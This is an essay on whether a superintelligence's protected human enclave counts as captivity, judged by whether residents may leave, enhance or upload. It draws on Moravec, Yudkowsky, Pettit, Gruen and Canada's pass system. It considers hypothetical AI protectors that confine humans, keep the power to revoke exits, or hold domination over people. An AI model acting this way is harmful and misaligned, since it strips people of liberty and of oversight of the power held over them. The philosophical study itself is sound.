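# The Right to Leave or Transform Oneself as the Test of Whether a Protected Human Enclave Is Captivity

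## A protected human enclave and the right to leave it

A protected human enclave is a hypothetical arrangement in which a much more capable AI civilization reserves a territory or domain for humans and keeps them safe there. The protector is the AI system or civilization that guarantees the enclave and could end that guarantee. Roboticists, AI theorists and science fiction writers have sketched versions of it for decades while speculating about how humans might live after superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. The enclave is all of Earth in some versions and a few space stations in others. In most, the inhabitants live in great comfort. It is less clear whether they would be guests, pensioners, pets or prisoners, and one proposed answer depends on whether they may leave.

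Two enclaves could offer the same comforts, medicine, food, long lives and safety from the outside world, but differ in whether their inhabitants may leave. One protector lets anyone walk out through the gate, while the other keeps the gate shut and turns back anyone who tries it. If nobody in either enclave tried to leave for a hundred years, both protectors would have done the same things to the same sort of people. The only difference would be what would have happened if someone had gone to the gate. Anyone who counts only how lives feel from the inside has to call the two enclaves equal.

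A thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) supports the opposite view. Emma is a whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, and a fictional company called OpenMind confines her to its research center and virtual environments. When asked early on, she says she would prefer to leave. Security defeats her escape attempts, and eventually she rarely makes any, but it stays in place around the clock. The paper concludes that this confinement curtails her freedom even when she is not trying to escape, as it does for a prisoner, and that it wrongs her because she is innocent. The roles in the enclave are reversed here, since humans are confining a digital being. The reasoning also applies only partly to an enclave whose gate stays shut for a century while no one wants to leave. Emma had said she wanted to go, and her later quiet looks like resignation.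 People who never wanted to leave have a weaker complaint, and it takes further argument to show that they have one at all.

### The exit test and its two halves

The exit test is the claim that an enclave is protection if its inhabitants may leave or transform themselves, and captivity if they may not. "Exit" covers leaving the enclave's territory and also leaving its way of life. The sentence packs together two claims that can come apart:

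- **Necessity:** an enclave is protection only if exit is open.
- **Sufficiency:** if exit is open, the enclave is protection.

Let O stand for "exit is open", P for "the enclave is protection" and C for "the enclave is captivity". Necessity is then P → O, and sufficiency is O → P. The wording "captivity if they may not" gives only not-O → C, which yields P → O only if no place is both protection and captivity. In ordinary speech, a place can be both. A patient in quarantine is safe and confined, and so is a witness whom the police will not let out of a safe house. The test therefore needs a narrower sense of "protection" than safety, because both of the enclaves above are safe by construction. The word has to describe the relationship between the people inside and whoever keeps them. The test also classes every enclave as either protection or captivity, so it has no intermediate category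 for one whose gate opens once in a generation.

A counterexample to the necessity claim would be an enclave that people cannot leave but that still counts as protection. A shelter whose keeper bolts the door during a lethal storm is a fair candidate. A counterexample to the sufficiency claim would be an enclave that people can leave but that is still captivity. People who define captivity as domination (being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used) will suspect that any protector strong enough to guarantee an enclave has such power over the people in it. One can consistently accept the necessity claim and reject the sufficiency claim, holding that an enclave is captivity if people cannot leave, but that being able to leave does little to show it isn't.

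The verb "may" matters too, because it refers to permission, and someone can have permission to leave but be unable to afford it or survive it.

### Four ways out

The proposal names four exits, and a protector could open some while it shuts others.

Moving out is the simplest way to leave the enclave, because a person crosses the border with the same body and mind. The difficulty is living outside, where beings much more capable than humans have arranged things to suit themselves.

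Enhancement means raising a person's mental or bodily capacities beyond the ordinary human range while the person continues to live. An enhanced person need not cross the border. Someone could multiply their memory tenfold and keep the same house, leaving the enclave's way of life but not its territory. Their neighbours would then live beside someone who outclasses them, which gives the other inhabitants a reason to restrict enhancement that they do not have for restricting departure.

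Uploading means copying the functional organization of a brain into a computer so that a mind runs there. Philosophers dispute whether the original person survives it. The computer might be inside or outside the enclave.

Joining the outside civilization means becoming a member with some part in its work and decisions. An ordinary human could in principle do this without changing, but a society of far faster and more capable minds would have little for such a member to do, so joining probably requires enhancement or uploading. It also requires the outside civilization's consent, since a protector's permission to leave does not oblige anyone else to admit the newcomer.

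The exits differ so much that the meaning of "or" in the test matters. On a lenient reading, one open exit is enough, while on a strict reading all four must be open. An enclave that lets its people upload but forbids every other exit passes on the lenient reading. But an inhabitant who believes that uploading kills the original and leaves a copy behind would say that no exit is open and that the protector has merely offered a painless death. The strict reading avoids this result, but it would count a protector as a captor for banning only one kind of enhancement on the ground that it endangered the neighbours.

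### Two early designs

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed terms for leaving a protected human enclave more than thirty years ago. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected that by about 2050 taxes on fully automated industries would support the whole human race. He saw this support as a pension and told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that governments could gradually lower the retirement age to birth. Robots would have no vote in this future. Laws built into the robot companies' software would keep the companies loyal, and the companies would jointly suppress any that went rogue.

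Moravec worried about the danger from people in this comfortable world, because biological humans have no built-in laws and one who converted into an extensible robot could become very dangerous. He expected some people to defy a ban in secret, leading to "very ugly confrontations" when they were discovered. If there were no limits, he expected transformed humans to trample the planet, on purpose or by accident. His compromise lets people on Earth perfect their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and longevity biologically, within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants major growth or robotic conversion must use what he called a "radical escape clause".

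The terms of leaving are severe. Those who leave renounce their legal standing as human beings, and with it police protection, the subsidized income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom there, with neither help nor interference from home. Whether these terms are fair is a separate question from whether people are free to leave. Moravec also allowed that voters might let a person hedge by having one copy emigrate while another, "psychologically modified to prefer staying", remained on Earth and helped to pay for the trip.

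That last detail is awkward for the sufficiency claim. Read literally, the exit test counts the copy on Earth as protected because it has the same legal right to leave as everyone else, even though someone has altered its mind so that it will not want to leave.

Space is dangerous in Moravec's scheme. The "Exes", his word for former humans and former companies living beyond Earth, continually redesign themselves and compete with one another, and those that fall behind risk being eaten for their matter and energy. He thought this might be the routine fate of humans who stayed too long on Earth before leaving. The rule on leaving never changes in his account, but leaving in the tenth decade may be much more dangerous than leaving in the first.

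Eight years later, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined an arrangement with an AI in charge. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a long proposal for building AI that is benevolent by design, and one interlude discusses what such an AI might do once it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky thought it would probably become a "Sysop", a single operating system underlying the whole Solar System. He argued that this shared system would prevent two dangers that arise if people keep founding independent communities, each run by its own AI. Sooner or later, one community would attack and absorb everyone who lacked perfect defences. And if perfect defences did exist, some ruler would use them to torture captive minds where nobody could intervene.

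The Sysop would then offer every living person a choice. They could upload and receive one six-billionth of the Solar System (the world had about six billion people at the time), stay behind on Old Earth, or stay for a while to think about it. Those who stayed would be "pedestrians", a borrowed term for people who choose to remain within human limits and twentieth-century technology despite having other choices. Pedestrians would be slow, but they would have rights, and nobody would be allowed to harm them.

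Yudkowsky thought it fair to leave Earth to the pedestrians who stayed if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as Earth does of the Solar System's mass. Earth holds about three millionths of that mass, so about 18,000 people out of six billion would be enough.

| | Earth under the escape clause (1993) | Old Earth under the Sysop (2001) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the terms | Human voters | The AI, guided by what individuals want |
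| Limits on those who stay | Improvement only within broad human bounds | No abuse or takeover of other minds; simple technology is the stayer's own choice |
| What a leaver gives up | Human legal standing, police protection, income, vote, residence on Earth | Biological life, by uploading; no legal penalty mentioned |
| What a leaver receives | Severance payment and freedom in space | An upload and an equal share of the Solar System |
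| Who governs the leaver | Nobody | The same Sysop |
| Time to decide | No deadline, but growing danger for latecomers | A stay on Earth to think it over |
| Return | Not offered | Not discussed |

Neither Moravec nor Yudkowsky stated the exit test. Moravec offered his clause as a safety measure for the people who remain, and Yudkowsky's offer follows from the respect for individual wills that he wanted the AI to have. Others can still apply the test to their arrangements, but the result is not as simple as both passing because both allow people to leave.

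On Moravec's Earth, major enhancement is available only to those who leave. His Earth is protection if being free to leave is enough, but captivity if people must also be free to enhance themselves where they live. In that case, the captor is a human electorate. His Earth is also an odd example of a protected enclave, because the protector of an enclave holds the power, and here humans write the laws that bind the machines.

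Old Earth does better on permission, since nobody there has to give up legal standing to change. People can also leave Old Earth, but they remain under the Sysop, which runs the territory outside as well. Yudkowsky expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth too, to stop anyone from founding a private hell or creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. Someone who objects to the Sysop therefore has nowhere to go, unless they can persuade it that its reasons for existing are mistaken. Whether that matters depends on what the inhabitants were supposed to be free from, which the exit test does not settle.

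Both designs were proposed tentatively and are now mainly of historical interest. Yudkowsky ended the passage by conceding that all of it might be as wrong as the best guesses of a million years ago. In a later essay, *Amputation of Destiny*, he turned against a similar scheme, the Culture of Iain Banks's novels, in which vastly superior machines called Minds look after a human population. He wrote that the problem with the Culture "is the Minds".

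The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* contains a broader catalogue of twelve futures, which Conn (2017) summarized in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Three of them resemble an enclave. Under a benevolent dictator, everybody knows that an AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. A protector god intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. A zookeeper keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Conn's summary distinguishes the three largely by how people feel about their situation and how much they know about it, and gives no terms for leaving any of them. The exit test would instead classify a zoo as protection if its residents could leave, however much they complained, and a dictatorship as captivity if nobody could leave, even if everyone enjoyed it.

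### Near statements from 2025 and 2026

Explicit statements of the exit test for a human enclave are hard to find, even in recent writing, but several texts come close in different ways.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a right of exit, but for digital people. Anyone who holds a saved copy of a digital person can restart that person, so the paper suggests considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently, together with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. This would be close to a right to stay switched off. The paper also suggests that sentient digital minds should have some capacity to express a desire to leave their circumstances. Being able to express that desire falls short of any version of the exit test, since prisoners can express it too.

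An appendix to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that artificial superintelligence might find it easy, fun and even moral to set up parts of Earth as a playpark, a "zoo" or a Garden of Eden where people "live happily and fulfilled". The same appendix applies the phrase "weaker version of slavery" to anything that explicitly limits human freedoms or constrains human behaviour. That description covers a shut gate, but also a speed limit and the Sysop's ban on torture, so it is too broad to distinguish captivity from ordinary law. The paper's scenarios also concentrate on futures in which humans and AI do not blend, which rules out most of the four exits from the start.

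Two posts on the forum LessWrong deal with growth more than departure. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, online by September 2025, describes a future in which AIs keep humanity alive and let it flourish on a tiny fraction of the available matter. Nobody forbids enhancement, but individuals' potential to reach the level of the strongest AIs is "cut short", because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation. Yudkowsky's equal shares would impose the same kind of ceiling, though a far higher one. If the exit test requires only permission, a humanity permanently limited in this way passes it.

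*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, online by December 2025, is closer in spirit. It favours a superintelligent world that leaves humans "the opportunity to grow up on their own terms", and it tries to define when a decision is a person's own. It proposes considering the many histories a person might live through, discarding those in which an outside power rewrites the person's mind, and treating what the person decides in the rest as the ground truth. A choice made by a rewritten brain does not count as the original person's choice. By that standard, the stay-at-home copy in Moravec's scheme has not chosen Earth on the original's behalf, whatever its legal right to leave. A defender of the exit test could adopt this condition and require the protector not to interfere with people's wishes, but the test would then cover more than whether people are free to leave.

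An undated post, *Sanctuary for Humans*, proposes walling off Earth or the Solar System and reserving it for humans forever. It argues that people who know they have a safe home will reason better about what to do with the rest of the universe, and that one star system out of perhaps a septillion is little to give up. The post sets no terms for leaving, which shows how easily the question of exit can be overlooked. The wall is meant to keep other things out, and it could do that while still letting people leave, but the post does not specify whether it would.

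The most direct use of the test's reasoning comes from readers arguing about the Culture. A commenter called conscious bob, answering a critic, pointed out that people leave and join the Culture all the time and that its citizens have physical and mental enhancements. This is an informal version of the sufficiency claim, that the complaint about living under the Minds fails because people can leave. *the culture novels as a dystopia*, an undated forum post, reaches the opposite verdict. It argues that the Minds' control is absolute, that humans have no real influence, and that their position is closer to that of pets than of independent agents. Both sides could accept that people can leave, but they disagree about whether that is what matters. Repeating that people can leave will not persuade someone who objects to the relationship between the Minds and the people who stay.

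*The Solved World*, an undated newsletter essay, considers the suggestion that a superintelligence could handle medicine and logistics and leave relationships, creative work, moral choices and political life to humans. This would be an enclave of activities instead of land. The essay makes the general objection that even a system producing only outcomes people would endorse can have a relationship to them that is incompatible with genuine freedom. If that is right, the sufficiency claim fails for anyone who stays, however easy it is to leave. The necessity claim survives, because nothing in the essay suggests that preventing people from leaving would improve the relationship.

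## What makes a protected place a place of captivity

The exit test classes a closed enclave as captivity, and checking that claim requires a definition of captivity that means more than "closed". In the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), the philosopher Lori Gruen defines a captive as a normally functioning adult whom others confine and control, and who relies on them for basic needs. Her 2014 collection of the same name covers humans and other animals. *Gruen Edits New Book on The Ethics of Captivity* (Robichaud, 2014) describes it as a mix of chapters by experts on particular kinds of captivity and essays by philosophers and social theorists.

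People can be confined, controlled or dependent without being all three, and in that case they are not captives in Gruen's sense. An army may confine a besieged city that grows its own food, and a patient on a ventilator may depend on a hospital that is willing to send her home. Suffering is not part of Gruen's definition. She describes laboratory chimpanzees that fall onto hard floors after keepers shoot them with tranquilizer darts, but she treats that suffering as a separate wrong because captives can also live in comfort. An enclave can therefore be a place of captivity even if its residents are comfortable.

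An enclave involves control and dependence almost by definition, because the protector keeps the inhabitants safe and could stop doing so. The degree varies. People who farm, practise medicine and govern themselves might need the protector only for defence, but if they would die without it, they still depend on the protector for a basic need. The idea of an enclave leaves only confinement open, and that depends on whether people can leave, which is probably why the exit test seems so natural. Gruen's word "confinement" fits a shut border better than a ban on enhancement, though, since someone who may not enlarge their memory is under another's control but can still walk wherever they like.

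Kind treatment does not rule out captivity either. In *Captive Wildlife Sanctuaries*, Catherine Doyle of the Performing Animal Welfare Society describes places that give tigers, elephants and bears a lifelong home after years in zoos, circuses or laboratories. The animals have relative freedom and a better life there, but Doyle still calls them captive. Gruen accepts that some captives, such as wild animals bred in captivity, would die if their keepers released them, so showing that an enclave is captivity does not by itself show that the protector should let its residents leave.

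### Inability, quarantine and guardianship

In 1900 no human could leave Earth, but humans were not captives, because captivity needs a captor and nobody was holding them there. The distinction between being unable to leave and being held captive is harder to apply to an enclave. A protector that declines to build spaceships for people who cannot build their own has refused them help, while one that dismantles the ships they have built is confining them. A protector might also fill the space outside with machinery among which no human could survive, for reasons that have nothing to do with humans. Its actions would then have made leaving impossible. Whether that is confinement seems to depend on whether the protector knew what it was doing to the inhabitants and could have left them a way through.

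Quarantine is harder to separate from captivity than inability is. A locked ward confines its patients, sets their routine and feeds them, so it has all of Gruen's elements of captivity. It differs in that doctors lock the ward because the patients endanger other people, and unlock it when a test comes back negative or the incubation period runs out. Neither event depends on the doctors' wishes. An enclave that a protector shut because humans endangered the outside world would resemble a quarantine, but if the danger lay in human nature, the condition for release would never be met.

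A protector would be most tempted to claim the exception for guardianship. Gruen excludes young children and adults with severe cognitive disabilities from her definition of captivity because they cannot care for themselves and so must rely on others anyway. A superintelligence could reply that every human is a child compared to it. Her definition gives that reply little support, because she counts a healthy adult elephant in a zoo as captive even though its keepers are far more intelligent. The relevant test is whether the elephant functions normally for an elephant.

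A place can hold people captive even if, as its protector might also argue, no human could manage alone outside it. Gruen counts captive-bred animals as captives, although they could not manage alone either. And if people cannot cope outside because the protector raised them never to need to, their helplessness is a poor excuse for keeping them in.

### The man who stays gladly

Peped's *Locke's analogy of the locked room* reprints a short example from John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room where there is a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company, and prefers to stay. Locke concludes that the man stays voluntarily, because he prefers to, but is not free to leave, because he could not get out if he changed his mind.

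Locke's example of the man in a locked room shows a lack of liberty, but captivity requires more than that. Just before it, Locke describes a man who is falling against his will and another whose arm strikes a friend in a convulsion. Both lack liberty, though neither is a captive. The man in the room is different because another person locked him in.

With that addition, the argument that a closed exit is enough for captivity runs as follows:

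1. If the exit is closed, an inhabitant who tried to leave would fail.
2. The attempt would fail because the protector would stop it, and not merely because the journey was too hard.
3. The protector controls the inhabitants' circumstances, and they rely on it for basic needs.
4. Adults whom another agent confines and controls, and who rely on that agent for basic needs, are captives whether or not they want to leave.
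5. So the inhabitants of a closed enclave are captives.

Most of this follows from the meanings of "closed" and "enclave", if we set aside cases of mere inability. The phrase "whether or not they want to leave" is the controversial part.

Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the right to leave as a test of captivity. *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit, 2009), a handout for a lecture at Cambridge, recalls his exchange with his critic John Bramhall. Bramhall asked whether a man deciding to play tennis is unfree if somebody has shut the door of the court without his knowing. Hobbes answered that the door is no impediment until the man has a will to play. On that view, a shut gate takes no freedom from people who never want to go through it.

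Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher of liberty, thought this could not be right, because a prisoner could then become free by losing the wish to get out. The walls and the guards would all still be there. Pettit puts the disagreement in symbols. Let A be staying and B leaving, and let P(Int if B) be the probability that the protector would interfere if someone chose to leave. For Hobbes, a person is more likely to be free the lower this sum is:

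P(A) × P(Int if A) + P(B) × P(Int if B)

In a perfectly contented enclave nobody chooses to leave, so P(B) is zero. The protector never interferes with staying, so the sum is also zero, even if the protector would stop anyone who tried to leave. Berlin requires P(Int if A) and P(Int if B) each to be low, however unlikely anyone is to choose B, so a closed enclave fails his condition.

Berlin's objection works best against a prisoner who has talked himself out of wanting to leave. It has less force for people whose contentment does not come from being confined, because they have not adapted to anything. Gruen distinguishes two ways of valuing liberty. If liberty is useful only because it helps people get what they want, then people who already have everything they want lose nothing without it. But if directing one's own life is itself part of a good life, they lose something even in perfect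 comfort. She quotes Alasdair Cochrane, who thinks that painless captivity does most animals no comparable harm because they cannot "frame, revise and pursue their own conceptions of the good". Most humans can, and the ability to revise matters most for a contented population, because a locked gate obstructs only the plans they have not made yet.

Contented residents who are locked in are captives on Gruen's definition, and Locke's reasoning supports that verdict. How badly the protector wrongs them is less clear, and probably depends on how likely they are to change their minds. If they were certain never to revise their plans, the loss would seem to matter little in practice, but the protector would also gain nothing by locking them in, since the lock only makes a difference if someone might try to leave.

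British judges have recently disagreed about a similar question. In the Cheshire West case of 2014, the UK Supreme Court adopted an "acid test" for people in care. According to the government's page on the *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, the test counted people as confined if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave. The 2014 ruling also assumed that people without the mental capacity to consent to their care could not validly consent to confinement, so an institution could not rely on their apparent contentment. On 2 June 2026, seven judges of the same court overturned that decision. According to a summary by the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the court held that the acid test was wrong and that someone who lacks capacity to decide where to live can still give subjective consent, which takes their situation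 outside the European Convention's right to liberty.

Three charities that had intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. Wells (2026) wrote in *The Discipline of Reasons* that the court had arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody shall be detained except by the law of the land.

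The ruling concerns people who need care, so it applies only loosely to competent adults. It does raise the possibility that a closed enclave could be something other than captivity if its inhabitants consent. Contentment would not be enough, because Locke's man is glad of the company but never agreed to be locked in. Suppose the inhabitants had agreed to stay. If the protector releases anyone who withdraws consent, the exit was never closed. If it refuses, it is holding people who no longer agree because they once did. Consent therefore excuses a closed exit only if people can bind their future selves to stay, which is a much stronger claim than that they are happy where they are.

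### A gate shut for safety

A keeper who bolts a shelter for an hour during a storm confines the people inside, controls them and keeps them alive, so they are captives for that hour under Gruen's definition. One can call this captivity brief and justified, or reserve the word for confinement that continues after the reason for it has ended. People usually use the word in the narrower sense, and adding an exception for emergencies would change the exit test only slightly.

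The exception has to be narrow, however. If opening the door would flood the shelter, the keeper must consider the other occupants. But if the only person at risk is an adult who knows about the storm and still wants to leave, the keeper is overriding that person's judgement about their own life. It also matters whether the closure ends when anyone can see through the window that the wind has dropped, or only when the keeper announces that it is safe. In an enclave, the danger might be something no human could detect or understand, and the inhabitants would then have only the protector's word that it still existed.

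### Canada's pass system

On the Canadian prairies, an emergency restriction led to a much longer one. Treaties of the 1870s between the Crown and First Nations there had set land aside as reserves. The government treated the people on them as its wards, protected dependants without full citizenship, and meant to train them to live like white farmers. Local officials called Indian agents already had great power over reserve life, and needy families relied on government rations, but the treaties had not allowed the government to confine people to the reserves.

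In May 1885, during the North-West Rebellion (now also called the Northwest Resistance), an army commander asked Edgar Dewdney, the Indian commissioner, to keep people on their reserves. Dewdney issued a notice on 6 May. The University of Saskatchewan's *Middleton Requests Indians be Confined to Reserves* describes it as an order that all loyal Indians must remain on their reserves. F. Laurie Barron, in *The Indian Pass System in the Canadian West, 1882-1935* (1988), describes it as advice, because the commissioner's office doubted that it had the legal power to confine them. He writes that the notice stayed in force for only six weeks.

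After the fighting ended, the restriction came back in a stronger form. In July, Hayter Reed, the assistant commissioner, proposed that no "rebel Indians" should leave a reserve without a pass. By 16 August he had started a broader scheme on his own authority. Nobody could leave without a pass, and the police were sending people back every day. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald approved the scheme soon afterwards and wanted loyal bands included.

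From 1886 the agents had books of printed passes. Anyone who wanted to leave needed one signed by an official, stating the purpose and length of the absence. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Pass System in Canada* adds that people often had to travel a long way to the agent's house without knowing whether he would be home or would agree. One surviving stub from 1889 is for picking berries, and another is for a man visiting his children at an industrial school. Agents had instructions to allow school visits only once every three months, unless a child fell ill.

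No law ever authorized the system. In August 1885 Reed admitted to Dewdney that it was "hardly supportable by any legal enactment" and appealed instead to common sense and the general good. Macdonald noted that officials could not punish anyone for "breaking bounds" and should not insist if people resisted on the ground of their treaty rights. Reed himself acknowledged those rights in 1893, when he wrote that First Nations had specifically stipulated, when they entered the treaties, that they should not be tied down to their reserves.

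Officials therefore enforced the rule by withholding rations from people who disobeyed it. They also had the police arrest people without passes and, where possible, prosecute them for trespass or vagrancy. In 1888 the police at Battleford received a telegraphed order to keep people without passes out of town and to try those who would not leave as vagrants. But the police grew uneasy about acting illegally. In 1892 judges and government lawyers told their commissioner, Lawrence Herchmer, that the system had no legal force, and in May 1893 he ordered his men to stop sending people back without legal justification. Reed was annoyed that the order had become public, and wrote that if officials had kept it quiet, people "might have remained for some time in ignorance".

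The system lasted in some places into the 1930s, and perhaps the early 1940s, but Barron finds that by the 1890s agents were granting passes almost on demand, for nearly any purpose, because people left anyway and the department wanted at least to know where they were. One group of Cree got a 75-day pass, which covered the whole summer. Barron concludes that the system was ineffectual from the beginning. The Canadian Encyclopedia emphasizes the harm, such as produce that spoiled while farmers waited for permission, parents whom officials kept from their children, and people too afraid of the agents to resist. These accounts are compatible because Barron works mostly from the letters of police and officials, which are a better record of the people who defied the rule than of those who stayed home because of it.

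Reed also argued that keeping people together while they trained for life among the whites protected them, because if scattered among communities they "would speedily be downtrodden and debauched". A protector could say much the same about humans and the civilization outside. Barron calls such arguments self-serving, and points out that the passes also reassured the settlers the government hoped to attract. The comparison with an enclave has limits, because Canada's government ruled on both sides of the reserve boundary and caused much of the danger itself. But the case supports the idea that control of movement can turn reserved land into captivity. The same people lived on the same land in April and September of 1885, with the same agents and rations, but by September the police were turning back anyone who left without a pass.

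### The doorkeeper's goodwill

Once agents granted nearly every request, someone on a reserve could usually leave, but anyone who followed the rule still had to ask, and the agent could refuse. A protected enclave might work the same way. Its protector lets everyone leave, and as far as anyone can tell will continue to, but could stop them at any time. If being able to leave is enough for a place to count as protection, such an enclave passes the test.

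Pettit defends an account of freedom as non-domination, on which people with a kind master are still unfree. Berlin held that people are free only if all the doors are open, and Pettit adds that no doorkeeper may have the power to close them. On Berlin's view, Pettit argues, a man facing a locked door could free himself by flattering its keeper until the keeper opened it. Pettit finds this absurd, for the same reason that Berlin found it absurd that a prisoner could free himself by changing his wishes.

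Suppose a friendly protector would never stop someone leaving, and a hostile one certainly would. If the chance that the protector is hostile is one in a million, so is the overall chance that it would stop a departure. This meets Berlin's requirement but not Pettit's, because Pettit wants the probability of interference to stay low even if the protector turns hostile.

People who equate freedom with non-interference can reply that a one-in-a-million risk is better than any human government has ever offered, and that Pettit is worrying about a situation that will almost certainly never arise. Yudkowsky gave them a further argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where he said that humans abuse power because evolution built them to, and that there is no basis for fearing the same of minds in general. If he is right, a protector's goodwill could be much steadier than a king's. But he made this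 conclusion conditional on the claim that power corrupts only humans, and the inhabitants of an enclave would have no obvious way to check that claim. They would have to rely on the protector, or on experts it had outclassed, for the one-in-a-million estimate. That is itself a kind of dependence, so Pettit's worry has some practical weight even for people who care only about risk.

Pettit's standard has a different weakness, in that it may count too much as captivity. A superintelligence strong enough to guard an enclave could also interfere with humans outside it, or in a world with no enclave. Yudkowsky thought that even if an AI chose never to acquire such power, the possibility would remain. If domination is captivity, then every human within reach of a superintelligence is a captive, with or without a gate, and the exit test no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another.

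It is better to keep captivity and domination apart. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald indulges her but could stop at any time. He dominates her, but he has not locked her in, and at the end of the play she walks out. People in an enclave with a gate that is open but that someone else could close are in a similar position. They are not captives on Gruen's definition, because they are not confined, but they are still subject to someone else's will. The sufficiency claim survives this objection if "protection" means only "not captivity", but an open gate is not enough if it means a relationship that people of equal standing could accept.

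### Exits that nobody can take back

A defender of the exit test can answer Pettit by requiring an exit that the protector cannot revoke. His objection is to exits that depend on the protector's continued permission, so it does not apply to this kind. Someone who has already left and is out of the protector's reach has such an exit, as does someone who has not yet left but owns a working ship that the protector cannot stop.

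Being out of the protector's reach is a hard condition to meet. A person who moves between two territories that the protector controls is still within its reach, as under Yudkowsky's Sysop. A promise that people will always be allowed to leave changes nothing if the protector can break it without consequence. So the reply depends on whether anything could bind an agent far stronger than the people it made the promise to.

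The protector's own design might secure people's freedom to leave. If its builders gave it a fixed aim of letting people go, and it could not or would not alter that aim, no one would need to restrain it from outside. Much work on AI design rests on this hope, and Yudkowsky assumed, as a matter of caution, that force could not constrain such a system. On Pettit's view, though, people would still depend on the protector's will, however reliable it was. One could answer that an agent that cannot change its mind about letting people go has no more power to confine them at will than a wall has. But it is difficult to distinguish such an agent from one that has merely behaved well so far.

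Physical limits would be a stronger guarantee. If defence beats attack at the limits of technology, someone who left with good enough defences could keep the protector out permanently. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* left open whether attack or defence would win. But perfect defences would also shelter the private torturers Yudkowsky feared, so a protector that shared his fear would have a serious reason to keep the power to revoke any exit.

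The remaining possibility is that other powers make the protector keep its word. This is roughly what happened in Canada. Reed had the passes, the rations and the prime minister's approval, but he needed a police force that answered to someone else. The police had their own standing among First Nations to protect, and their commissioner could ask judges whether the orders were lawful. Many people also refused to obey, and the police could not hold them all. Pettit's remedy against domination is similar, since he wants law to protect each citizen and political and economic security to back that protection.

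In an enclave, the protector might be the police, the judge and the other party to the treaty all at once, and the inhabitants could do little by refusing. Several AI systems of comparable strength could better protect the right to leave if each had a reason to punish the others for blocking it. They would have to be separate, because a single outside guarantor strong enough to overrule the protector would itself control who could leave. Separate systems might still agree to block the exit, and the inhabitants would then be no better protected than under a single protector.

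Weaker safeguards could still help. If a protector had given away so many ships that it would need thirty years to find and disable them, it could close the gate only slowly, and every adult alive at the time would have a chance to leave first. That would be much better than a gate that could shut overnight, although people would have to notice the change in time and be willing to give up their homes because of it. The protector would still have the same power over anyone who chose to stay.

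## What an open exit does for those who stay

Most people in a comfortable enclave would probably never leave, so the open gate has to benefit those who stay. The protector might treat residents better because it knows they could go. Their staying might also count as accepting its power over them.

### Departure and complaint

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how firms, parties and states recover from decline, the economist Albert Hirschman worked out how the threat of departure affects those in charge. In Nigeria in the 1960s, he had seen the state railway carry freight badly and lose it to lorries, even on journeys of several hundred miles where trains ought to have been cheaper. The book grew out of his puzzlement that this competition had not made the railway improve. He concluded that the shippers most likely to complain had already switched to lorries, and that the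 lost income put little pressure on the railway because public money covered its deficits.

Hirschman's general theory describes the same process in any organization. Quality slips for a reason the managers could fix. Some members leave, which he called exit. Others stay and complain to the managers or anyone who will listen, which he called voice. Falling revenue or complaints alert the managers, who look for the cause but may not fix it. If too few members leave, the managers don't notice the departures, but if too many leave at once, the loss can ruin the organization before it has time to recover. Hirschman therefore thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, who leave at the first sign of trouble, and inert ones, whose money keeps it going in the meantime.

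Loyalty, in Albert Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps people in an organization longer than its quality alone would. It also strengthens voice, because people who mean to stay have more reason to try to improve the place. A threat to leave carries more weight when it comes from someone who would plainly hate to go. But loyalty so strong that leaving becomes unthinkable removes the threat.

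An open exit can hurt those who stay, because the people who care most about quality leave first when it falls, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's best-known example is a declining state school. The parents who would have fought hardest to rescue it move their children to private schools, and the school gets worse with less resistance.

Something similar could happen in an enclave with 10,000 residents, of whom 200 read the protector's announcements, call meetings and draft petitions. They are probably more curious and confident than their neighbours, which makes them more likely to leave. If 150 of them go, the population falls by only 1.5 per cent, but the enclave loses three quarters of the people who would have stood up to the protector.

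A ruler can use an open exit to get rid of critics. Hirschman observed that Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile, and that some monopolists welcome a little competition because it takes away their most troublesome customers. A protector that wanted a quiet enclave might therefore let anyone leave and offer its critics excellent terms outside. It would pass the exit test, but the people who stayed would be easier to neglect.

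Hirschman's book also contains the more hopeful thesis that complaints work best when the people complaining could plausibly leave. Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, thinks readers have largely overlooked this thesis. A husband who knows that his wife can get a divorce, a job and a safe place to live has a reason to listen to her, and if he does, she may never need to leave.

Taylor combines the two effects by asking what happens to the most vulnerable members as leaving gets easier. At first they lose, because only the advantaged are able to go, and those who go no longer speak up within the group. If leaving keeps getting easier, the vulnerable can eventually threaten to leave too, and may end up safer than they were when no one could leave. On this view, an exit that only a gifted minority can use is the worst kind for those who stay, and the remedy is to make everyone else able to use it.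 That answers the worry about who leaves first, as long as someone in charge cares when people leave.

### A protector that needs nobody

The Nigerian railway could ignore departures because the treasury paid its bills. A superintelligent protector could ignore them even more easily, because it would not need human labour, taxes or soldiers, and would have fewer people to look after if residents left.

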